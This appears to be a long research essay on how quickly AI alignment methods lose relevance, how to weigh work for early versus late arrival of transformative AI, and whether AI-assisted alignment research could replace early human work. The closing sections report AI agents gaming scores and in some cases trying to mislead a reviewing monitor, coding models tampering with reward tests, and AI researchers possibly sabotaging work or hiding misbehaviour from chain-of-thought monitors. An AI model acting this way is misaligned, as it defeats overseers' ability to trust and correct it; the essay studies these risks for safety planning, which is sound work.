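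Caballero and Jaffe (1993) offer the closest parallel in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, because they separate the loss of an idea's commercial value from the loss of its usefulness to later inventors. They estimated commercial value from 567 large American firms, and found that a firm that invented nothing lost about 4% of its value a year relative to its industry. To estimate usefulness, they traced over 80,000 citations from a sample of 12,592 patents granted between 1975 and 1992 to earlier patents, as far back as 1900. If inventors cite older patents less than one would expect from the number available, the old ideas have presumably become less useful to them.

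Usefulness fell by about 7% a year on average over the century. At that rate, a solution found in 2030 would keep 17% of its relevance in 2055. But the rate rose from about 3% at the beginning of the century to 10–12% in 1990. Caballero and Jaffe's model fitted the citations much better when obsolescence depended on how many new ideas had appeared since, rather than only on how many years had passed.

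A fixed yearly rate is a serious problem in AI because the pace of research can change. Obsolescence would nearly stop during a deliberate halt, but if AI speeds up AI research, a few years could bring as much obsolescence as a decade used to. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. If new ideas had sped up by the same factor, a yearly rate of 3% would become about 6%, and the half-life would fall to 12 years. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of ideas, so this is only a rough indication of the size of the effect. Cook and Corlouer's model can't represent this effect because they treat safety research and AI capabilities as independent.

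The field's own history gives another rough check. Of the eleven topics on the 2014 and 2016 lists, three were in use in adapted form by 2026, and three more survived as concepts. Counting only the three in use gives a loss of about 12% a year over an average of eleven years. Also counting each surviving concept as half a success lowers this to about 8%. Most of the topics were open questions, though, so some of what these figures count as lost was never a working result. For a solution aimed at language models, around 7–12% a year seems a more reasonable starting point than 3%, but I would not be surprised by a value well outside that range.

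### When relevance falls all at once

A constant rate describes a large collection of inventions better than it describes any one of them. Pakes and Schankerman let the rate change as patents aged and found almost no change, although de Rassenfosse and Jaffe found that inventions lost value faster in their first two years. A single alignment solution might work perfectly until one of its assumptions stops being true, then stop working entirely.

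The formula can describe sudden failure if relevance means the probability that a solution works. If 1,000 methods each have a 3% chance of failing completely in any year, about half will still work after 23 years, even though none of them decays gradually. A researcher who has only one method can read the same curve as the chance that it still works.

The rate is much higher, however, if a method has several parts that must all work. The 2030 method relies on learning from human text, on raters and on a lie detector. If each part has a 3% chance a year of failing, independently of the others, each has a 47% chance of still working in 2055, and the chance that all three do is about 10%. If the parts tend to fail together, for instance because the same new design breaks all of them, the chance that the whole method survives is higher, up to 47%.

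Paradigm changes make the average misleading in another way. Suppose the method loses 1% of its relevance a year while the paradigm lasts, and each year there is a 5% chance of a paradigm change that removes nine-tenths of what remains. Ignoring any changes after the first, the method's expected relevance in 2055 is about 28%, roughly the same as with steady depreciation at 5%. But its actual relevance will be 78% if the paradigm has lasted and 8% if it has changed. The average is useful for deciding in 2030 whether to do the work, but not for engineers in 2055, who will know which paradigm they have.

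The formula also can't produce a negative number, even though an outdated solution can do harm. If a method no longer works but still passes its own tests, developers might deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

### Why a late arrival suggests a new paradigm

A later arrival date means that a solution has to wait longer, and it also makes a change of paradigm more likely. The calculations so far include only the first effect. A simple calculation shows how large the second could be.

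Suppose there is a 50% chance that the current paradigm can produce transformative AI. If it can, there is an 80% chance of arrival by 2035. If it can't, researchers must find something new, and the chance of arrival by 2035 is only 20%. Out of 100 equally likely futures:

| | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival after 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm is enough | 40 | 10 |
| Current paradigm is not enough | 10 | 40 |

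Transformative AI arrives after 2035 in 50 of these futures, and the current paradigm was enough in only 10 of them. Someone who learns in 2035 that it hasn't arrived should therefore lower their probability that the current paradigm is enough from 50% to 20%.

This reduces a solution's expected relevance even if the solution doesn't age. Suppose a solution for language models keeps 80% of its relevance if the paradigm survives and 10% if it doesn't. Its expected relevance is 66% for an arrival by 2035 but 24% for a later one, entirely because the paradigm is less likely to survive until a later arrival.

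The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Given the same chances of arrival by 2035, forecasters who were 90% confident in the current paradigm would still be 69% confident after a late arrival. The reason for the delay also matters. Suppose a deliberate halt has a 25% chance of preventing any arrival before 2035, whichever paradigm is right. A late arrival then lowers the original 50% only to 32%, because a halt might explain the delay. Forecasters who know that a halt caused the delay have little reason to lower the 50% at all.

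Cook and Corlouer's question about language models partly allows for this, since they ask what would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. Anyone answering carefully should already treat the delay as a sign that the paradigm may have changed. But converting the answer into a yearly rate and applying it to early arrivals of AGI as well is misleading. At 16% a year, more than half of the research would be irrelevant after five years, even if AGI came from a direct descendant of the same language models. It would be better to estimate separately how fast a solution ages within a paradigm and how likely the paradigm is to have survived, given each arrival date.

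### How much a broken solution is worth

A solution that no longer works may still shorten the search for a replacement. Engineers could reuse its tests, avoid approaches its inventors had ruled out, or keep one component and rebuild the rest, much as researchers kept the reward model from the Atari experiments when they moved to language models.

Suppose that a replacement would take ten years from scratch but six with the broken solution as a starting point. If the old solution has a 20% chance of working unchanged in 2055, it saves all ten years in that case and four years otherwise. The expected saving is

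0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 years

The solution's relevance is then 0.2 if measured as the probability that it works, but 0.52 if measured as the share of work it saves. The decline in citations that Caballero and Jaffe measured is a better guide to the second figure, because they estimated how useful old ideas were for producing new ones. Their rate of 7% a year is little evidence of whether an old method would still work without changes.

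Cook and Corlouer note that outdated research can still make later work cheaper, for example by attracting talent to the field. But they set α to zero in their main estimates, which leaves this benefit out. If α were 0.3, a field whose stock of relevant research had shrunk to a tenth would still produce new research half as fast as before for the same spending.

Suppose engineers need ten years to develop an alignment solution for a new system from scratch, but only six if they start from the old solution. If they learn the new system's design seven years before deployment, the old solution lets them finish a year early instead of three years late. With twelve years' notice, they would finish in time without it, so it only saves them work. With two years' notice, they finish four years late instead of eight, and developers must still either wait or deploy the system without a working solution.

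The notice could be much shorter than that. Cook and Corlouer consider a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive, and guess that it would last half a year. They expect that doubling research spending during this period would produce less than 4% more research. A broken solution would then be enough only if repairing it took no more than a few months.

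## Should research now aim at an early arrival of transformative AI or a late one?

Someone who wants to help align transformative AI doesn't know whether it will arrive in 2029 or 2055, and good preparation for one date can be poor preparation for the other. A researcher who was sure of 2029 would work on the language models that exist now, while one who was sure of 2055 might do more good by training students. To choose between these plans, a researcher has to estimate how likely each date is and how much good a unit of work aimed at that date would do if it turned out to be right, which is called the work's leverage. An unlikely date can deserve most of the effort if the leverage is high enough.

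### Why the timing of work matters

Toby Ord described the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He relied on expert surveys with median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, so he was planning for a risk 25 to 35 years away.

Nearsightedness, one of Ord's five effects, is a reason to wait. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known any of this when she began, but starting so early left more to luck. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

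Losing nine-tenths over 25 to 35 years means losing about 7–9% a year, which is close to the 7–12% estimated from patent citations and alignment's history for a solution aimed at language models. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Ord also counted work that others would have done anyway and work that later tools would make easier.

The other effects are reasons to start early. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in ability, such as by earning a degree or running an organisation better. Growth increases the labour available later. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart, and that growth slows once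 the people most likely to join have joined.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If alignment takes many such steps, a huge effort in the final few years can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

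He concluded that people should mostly recruit, train and set the course first, and leave most specific research for later. He allowed some exceptions, all of them cases where early research is valuable for what it leads to rather than for its own results. Early research can show whether a risk is real and which parts of it matter, make a subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, and give a young movement something concrete to raise money for.

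When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again twelve years later, one reader largely agreed with it and complained that talent and money had repeatedly left the projects that made the community grow. But some research from those years did better than Ord's guess would suggest. The method of learning from human feedback that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017 was in commercial use within five years. Ord's advice to delay also assumed a date for the risk that many forecasters now consider late. If the risk is ten years away rather than thirty, nearsightedness is a smaller problem and recruits have much less time to recruit others.

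### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) that society had little reason to work on AI risk so early. He compared AI systems to firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful than most individuals and, he said, smarter. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them under control, and he saw no reason why these would fail with AI. People could therefore wait and deal with problems as they appeared.

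Hanson's main exception was "foom", a sudden local takeoff in which a small team finds an improvement that helps its AI system find further improvements, and within hours or months the system is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody would have time to react, so safety would depend on the system's initial design. He thought this unlikely. The only other good reason he found for early effort was a wish to have the present generation control all future ones, which he considered very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

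In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued for waiting because people will know more later and resources they save now will buy more then. He did not accept that the field needed time to grow. He said nobody in the year 1000 should have founded a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction, because a field is worth building only shortly before people want to use it.

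Hanson accepted that the calculation changes if AI could arrive without warning. If the average wait is two centuries but AI is equally likely to appear in any year, the chance that it appears next year is half a percent, which he thought high enough to act on. But most technical progress comes in many small steps, so he expected plenty of warning, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In Hanson (2022), *Why not wait on AI risk?*, he wrote that it seemed years since others in the debate had engaged with him.

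The estimate of a century now looks like the weakest part of his case. By his rule, people should start a field about as long before they need it as it takes to build. AI governance took roughly ten years to grow from an idea into a field with hundreds of practitioners. On most current forecasts, it is therefore already time to build, even without a sudden takeoff.

### The case against waiting

In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against waiting. He accepted that nobody could yet write an artificial conscience for the AI systems of 2075, but he thought researchers could already study problems that affect many kinds of mind. For example, a system that learns from reward may find a way to set its own reward, as one evolutionary program did when it changed its score to a very high number.

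He gave several reasons not to leave such problems to later researchers with better information. One is that experience with weak systems can be misleading. In hundreds of millions of years, animals never evolved protection from heroin, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. Similarly, a way of training AI might work well up to human level and fail only beyond it, when people could no longer correct the mistake. Another is that the step from human-level to far more capable AI might take only days or months. Research also tends to take longer than people expect. At a conference in 1956, leading AI researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language.

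Alexander was right about reward, since coding models now tamper with the tests that determine their rewards. His other two examples have mattered less so far. One was a system that anyone could control by promising it an enormous reward, however implausible the promise. The other was a machine that takes orders too literally, but language models usually understand what people mean. His record suggests that people can identify an important problem decades early but can't easily tell which of the problems they list will turn out to be important.

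*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, argues that a slow takeoff can be dangerous too. One worry it raises is that alignment makes systems more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.

Hanson answered in the comments that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take. If so, serial depth hardly matters. Others disagreed. One wrote that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows with the time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, 100 programmers working for one year produce only a fifth as much as ten programmers working for ten years, though both groups put in 100 working years.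 The same commenter noted that many small teams can be efficient if the problem needs only one breakthrough and each team has its own chance of making it.

Another point in the reply is that only some resources can be saved for later. A funder can invest money now and spend it in 2040, but a researcher who does no alignment work this year doesn't create an extra researcher in 2040. Even saved money may not help much if the field by then has plenty of funds and too few people to hire. Hanson's argument therefore applies better to money than to the time of people who already know the subject.

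### A formula for comparing early and late work

One commenter suggested that if a sudden takeoff and a slow one are equally likely, and the slow one would attract ten times as much funding, researchers today should prepare for the sudden one. Others will take care of the slow one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already developed this idea for early and late arrivals. He called AI "soon" if it arrived within 20 years, and "later" if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. The value of an extra unit of work on either problem is

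value = probability of facing the problem × chance that the extra unit solves it

The second factor depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. Suppose it could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 working years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 1,000 working years to 10,000 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes ten times as much work. An extra working year is therefore worth ten times as much to a field that will end up with 1,000 working years as to one that will end up with 10,000. It doesn't matter whether the extra year comes first or last, because early researchers who answer the easy questions leave harder ones for everyone else.

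Cotton-Barratt also allowed for nearsightedness, by multiplying by the relevance that present work will have when people need it. Comparing the two problems gives

early value / late value = (early probability / late probability) × (early relevance / late relevance) × (total late work / total early work)

He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, and used the medians. An early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late problem would eventually get 10 times as much work. The result is

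0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An early arrival was much less likely than a late one, but research aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have time to do that research.

This version assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that a field grows exponentially from the work people have already done in it. If someone increases all past work on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher for good. By the logarithmic rule, an extra 1% is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so a late problem no longer suffers from having more work done on it. What matters is how much one unit adds in percentage terms, and it adds more where people have done less:

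early value / late value = (early probability / late probability) × (past late work / past early work)

The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much past work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On that estimate, work on a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on an early one. But the simplified formula leaves out nearsightedness. Multiplying by the 1.5 from the first model to account for it gives 0.99, which makes the two kinds of work about equally valuable.

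These numbers are based on very few opinions. The ratio of probabilities came from eight estimates and each of the other numbers from five, all from one institute.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probability / late probability | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Early relevance / late relevance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total late work / total early work | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past late work / past early work | 1 | 3 | 10 |

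Combining all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He also noted that the total amount of work is uncertain, and that one should average the value of an extra year of work over the possible totals. If the late problem will get either 1,000 or 100,000 working years, with equal probability, an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 2,000, because nearly all its value comes from the case with the smaller total. The factor of 10 may therefore be too high if the late total is less certain than the early one.

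He thought the truth lay somewhere between his models. He was fairly confident that preparing for one arrival date, early or late, was not hundreds of times better than preparing for the other, so an excellent opportunity to do one often beats an ordinary opportunity to do the other. More tentatively, he suggested that the field was neglecting early arrival. He suspected that people avoided such work for fear of looking silly, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time.

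### The formula with present forecasts

The ratio of probabilities has changed a great deal since 2015. The table shows both models recalculated with forecasts from the first half of 2026 and every other median unchanged from 2015. It is only an illustration, because the forecasts refer to different events and the boundary between early and late is 10 to 13 years away instead of 20, depending on where each forecaster gave a usable figure.

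| Forecast | Boundary | Early / late probability | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2015 | 2035 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2039 | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| Ord | 2038 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2037 | 3.2 | 48 | 9.5 |

Kokotajlo's row uses figures that Ord quotes in *Broad Timelines*, which give a 76% chance of arrival before January 2037. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, which would raise the ratio further.

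But the other inputs would have changed too. If late AI arrives 20 years after early AI, and work on language models loses relevance at 7–12% a year, that work is 4 to 11 times as relevant to the early case, not 1.5 times. However, early arrival is much less neglected than it was, because most of the field now works on current models. The late case might eventually get only three times as much work as the early one, instead of ten. With a relevance ratio of 6, Ord's even odds would then give 1 × 6 × 3 = 18, about the same as before.

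The second model is much more sensitive to these changes. In 2015 the institute's researchers thought the late problem had received more work, but the opposite may be true now. If people have done three times as much work on the early problem as on the late one, Ord's result in the last column falls from 3 to 0.33, and the late problem becomes the better choice again. Neither calculation includes research by AI systems, which could do far more work on either problem than people do.

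### Why researchers and funders get different advice

In a note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill set aside how likely each scenario is and consider only where leverage is highest. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably does this first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, China may be ahead, and other companies may have overtaken the current leaders. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary life.

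For work against AI takeover, they calculate

good done = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

The second factor is how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. Preventing one achieves less if a dictator or a war is likely to ruin the future anyway. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated this factor for each date by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. These were the chances that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society doesn't go wrong in how it reflects on its values and reconciles them. The results are on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

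| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these figures the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one according to Taylor, and 1.54 times according to MacAskill. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if the date were 2035. She should aim at 2027 instead if she could reduce it by more than 1.29 points there, or 1.54 on MacAskill's figures. For 2035 against 2045 they report ratios of 1.93 and 1.58. (Taylor's own four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would lower her ratio to about 1.75.)

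Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that people who know the field well can pass this test, and so should aim at the early date. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarce and there will be no time to train more. They recommend that funders aim at a date closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, whereas eight more years would allow new organisations to grow and might let funders pay for AI labour. They report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035, though governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too.

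For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour planning for transformative AI to arrive around 2045. Such work matters only if humans stay in control, which they think is more likely if AI comes late.

The advice to funders depends on what they can buy. They can quickly spend billions on computing power and political campaigns, so money could still matter in the 2027 scenario. The advice to researchers has become dated, because by late 2026 that scenario was only about a year away and someone who was not already doing relevant work could hardly affect it.

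Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. They write that on a different day they could easily have ranked the short scenario highest. They had expected the future to look better the later AI came, and changed their minds mainly because they realised how much more likely China was to lead in the later scenarios. Anyone who disagrees with them about Chinese leadership would give the 2045 scenario a higher value. They consider the formula more important than the results, which seems right, since it can be used with any estimates.

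### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for many possible dates at once. He warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear, because it may not become clear until transformative AI is almost there. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify.

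Ord is less sure that people who already work on AI risk need to hear this. They may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, and so neglect work that takes years to have an effect. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, a project that takes twelve years keeps only half, because his median is twelve years away. To be the better choice, it would have to be more than twice as good as an alternative that has its effect immediately.

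Some projects would easily pass that test. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to the risk of coming too late, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Alignment research is also more neglected now than it will be later, and he accepts that this can matter more than the risk of lateness. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the uncertain date.

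Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* mostly accepted its wide range of dates, but not all of them accepted its advice. One, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, thought most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter argued that such scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. The commenter also expected work aimed at early arrival to be fairly useful if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late arrival would less often be useful if AI came early.

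That last claim is plausible for people and general skills, since someone who spends 2027 studying language models will still know how to run experiments in 2037. It is much less plausible for the methods themselves over several decades if they lose relevance at roughly 7–12% a year.

A second commenter thought the field was doing too little to hedge against early arrival. The commenter argued that alignment researchers are unlikely to finish in time if AI comes soon, so more people should try to delay it, and that much research on AI's other problems assumes people will have decades to act on the results. Some readers of Taylor and MacAskill's note thought instead that the community neglected later dates. Nobody in these discussions had counted how many people are preparing for each date, and Ord admits that he doesn't know either.

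### Four kinds of work at three arrival dates

A year of research can go into different kinds of work, and the usefulness of each depends differently on when transformative AI arrives. The percentages in the table assume that methods for current models lose 7–12% of their relevance each year. The other entries are judgements.

| Kind of work | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 10 years | Arrival in 30 years |
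|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for current models | Keep about 70–80% of their relevance | Keep about 30–50%, and more if the paradigm lasts | Keep about 3–12%, mostly as a starting point for something new |
| General theory | Almost certainly unfinished | Useful if it explains neural networks | Most likely to be useful, if someone can apply it to the new systems |
| Training researchers | New people contribute for about a year | Each contributes for several years | They can train successors, but many will have left |
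| Founding institutions | Barely running | Established, perhaps with some influence | Could have great influence, or have closed or changed their aims |

Methods for current models are the clear choice for arrival in three years, since little else will be ready. The choice between research and training is harder than the table suggests. Suppose an experienced researcher can spend a year on a method for current models or on training a student. The student needs two years to become productive, then does half as much as the experienced researcher, and has a 5% chance of leaving the field each year. All research loses relevance at 9% a year. The value of each choice when AI arrives, in working years of relevant research, would be:

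| The researcher's year goes into | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 10 years | Arrival in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method for current models | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Training a student | 0.47 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Training does better for both of the later dates, but it is no more valuable at 30 years than at 10, because by year 30 the student's early research is out of date and the student may have left. Ord's argument about growth requires the advantage to keep growing, which happens only if students go on to train others.

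If the two later dates are equally likely, the researcher should work on current models only if she is at least 87% sure that AI will arrive in three years. But that threshold assumes every working year is equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt's first model suggests dividing the value of each year by the total amount of work the field will have done when AI arrives. If that total is three times as large after 10 years as after 3, and ten times as large after 30, the threshold falls to about 58%. It would fall further if the student would have found another teacher anyway.

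Institutions should follow a similar pattern to training but take longer to produce results. The Indian think tank whose former associates reportedly carried out the reforms of 1991 seemed to achieve nothing in its first ten years. If its founders had expected the crisis within three years, they would have been right to do something else. A longer wait also gives an institution more time to lose its funding or its purpose, so a later arrival is not always better for it.

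Of the four, theory depends most on what kind of AI arrives. By Dewey's reasoning, it is more likely to help after 30 years than after three, because AI systems are more likely to be of a new kind by then. Theory may also have the greatest serial depth. Each result tends to depend on earlier ones, so even a large group that started in 2050 might not finish by 2055. A few people who start now could therefore contribute more than many who start later, provided that they have chosen the right questions, though nearsightedness makes it hard to know whether they have.

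Wiblin's interview with Ord ends with the point that the field as a whole should cover each plausible date, but individuals can specialise, so nobody has to do all four. An engineer who understands current models and can start tomorrow has an advantage over a first-year student if transformative AI arrives in three years. The student would need most of that time to become useful, and so loses little by preparing for 2036 or 2055.

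## Will AI-assisted research make early solutions unnecessary?

The case for early alignment work looks weaker if AI systems will eventually do most of the research. Suppose that by 2053 companies can run a million copies of an AI researcher, and transformative AI arrives in 2055. A method that a few hundred people worked out in 2030 may then seem to have little value.

The argument that AI-assisted research will make early solutions unnecessary has two premises. One is that, near the arrival date, AI systems will do far more research than people can do now. The other is that they will be able to study the system that needs aligning, or a close relative of it, whereas people in 2030 have to guess what it will be like. Even if both are true, early human work would add little only if people can also trust the AI systems' research and get it in time.

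### How much research AI could do

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run each one falls about tenfold and the computing power available for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

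Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment from 2030 to 2055, which makes 25,000 working years. In 2053 AI systems match the output of those 1,000 people, and their number then grows 25-fold a year. After T years they will have done

1,000 × (25^T − 1) / ln 25 working years

Over two years this comes to about 194,000 working years, nearly eight times what the people did in 25 years. Under the logarithmic rule in Cotton-Barratt's first model from 2015, an extra year of human work in 2030 would be worth about a ninth as much as it would be without AI.

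MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a manual search for new drugs matters only until that AI arrives, because its results will then far exceed the earlier ones. The calculation assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue and that each copy of the AI is as useful as a person.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues for a strong version of the second premise, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers had no grand theory of why planes crash but discovered metal fatigue, required inspections and went on to the next problem. Nobody works on keeping flying saucers in the air, and if someone invents one, engineers will test it and fix it. On this view, preparing in 2030 for an unknown system of 2055 is like working on flying saucer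 safety before flying saucers exist.

The history of the 2014 and 2016 research lists partly supports him, since the ideas that reached language models got there through experiments on working systems. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that experience with weak systems can mislead. He imagines Decker enslaved by demons who think far more slowly than Decker does. While Decker is weak, he does their paperwork, flatters them and learns not to try to escape. The demons then see no reason to worry about their plan to make millions of copies of people like him and give them superhuman strength. An AI system might similarly behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave.

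### The evidence so far

Anthropic has tested how well its models can do alignment research. In an early experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision, which Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a well-taught strong model. The nine agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

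Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then turned to ten alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 began with a shared survey of published research. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. The copies repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. The score on each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

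According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it, and that stronger human researchers might have done better. The experiment is better evidence that AI can search through many methods cheaply, at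 about $4 an hour against $150 for a person, than that AI has better ideas.

The agents also relied on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. In one check, agents given the survey of published research closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%, although the team ran each version only once. People had also written most of the tests. Early research can therefore give AI agents a starting point, even if they soon improve on it. But the 2023 approach was only three years old when the agents used it, and by 2053 AI systems might have produced a much larger literature of their own.

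AI has done worse in tests of more open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They misjudged what would be good enough to publish, handled dead ends badly and drifted from their instructions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people were still pivotal when agents designed new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at locating cheating in research.

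This can be reconciled with another result from Chen and colleagues, whose agents did no better when they started from a human idea. In that experiment, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, which is much of what the agents in the other tests found difficult. These weaknesses might well disappear long before 2055, so they are a stronger reason not to rely on AI researchers in 2027 than in the running example.

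### Trusting the AI researchers

People can't rely on AI to work out whether the first AI systems that do alignment research can be trusted. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goal of building an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier, so people should aim for it first and have the system help with the rest. But a system this capable might sabotage the research to gain power, or hold back its best ideas. Before AI systems can do alignment research on a large scale, people need at least enough of a solution to prevent this, detect it, or get good work from a system they can't trust.

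Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success, particularly for research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. He is less confident about conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a superintelligent system to be safe, because people can check it only by thinking about it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) also separates conceptual research from running experiments and from training particular systems. Anthropic's agents ran experiments and trained models but did very little conceptual research.

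Even honest AI researchers could lead people to wrong conclusions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely give a dangerous system a chance to take control just to see whether it would take it. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests, and judge how reliable those signs are. If developers train an AI researcher to produce work that people approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, and the ones they miss will remain. It may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that this is a test.

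A large body of AI-assisted research may also look more convincing than it is. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the system has about a 0.03% chance of passing all five. But if the same AI model designed all five and they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%. Later work would eventually expose such an error in most sciences, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, people might deploy the system first.

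Cheating was rare in the work on ten failures, where a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and warns that future models might not. The monitor could therefore stop working for the same reason as the chain-of-thought check in the 2030 recipe.

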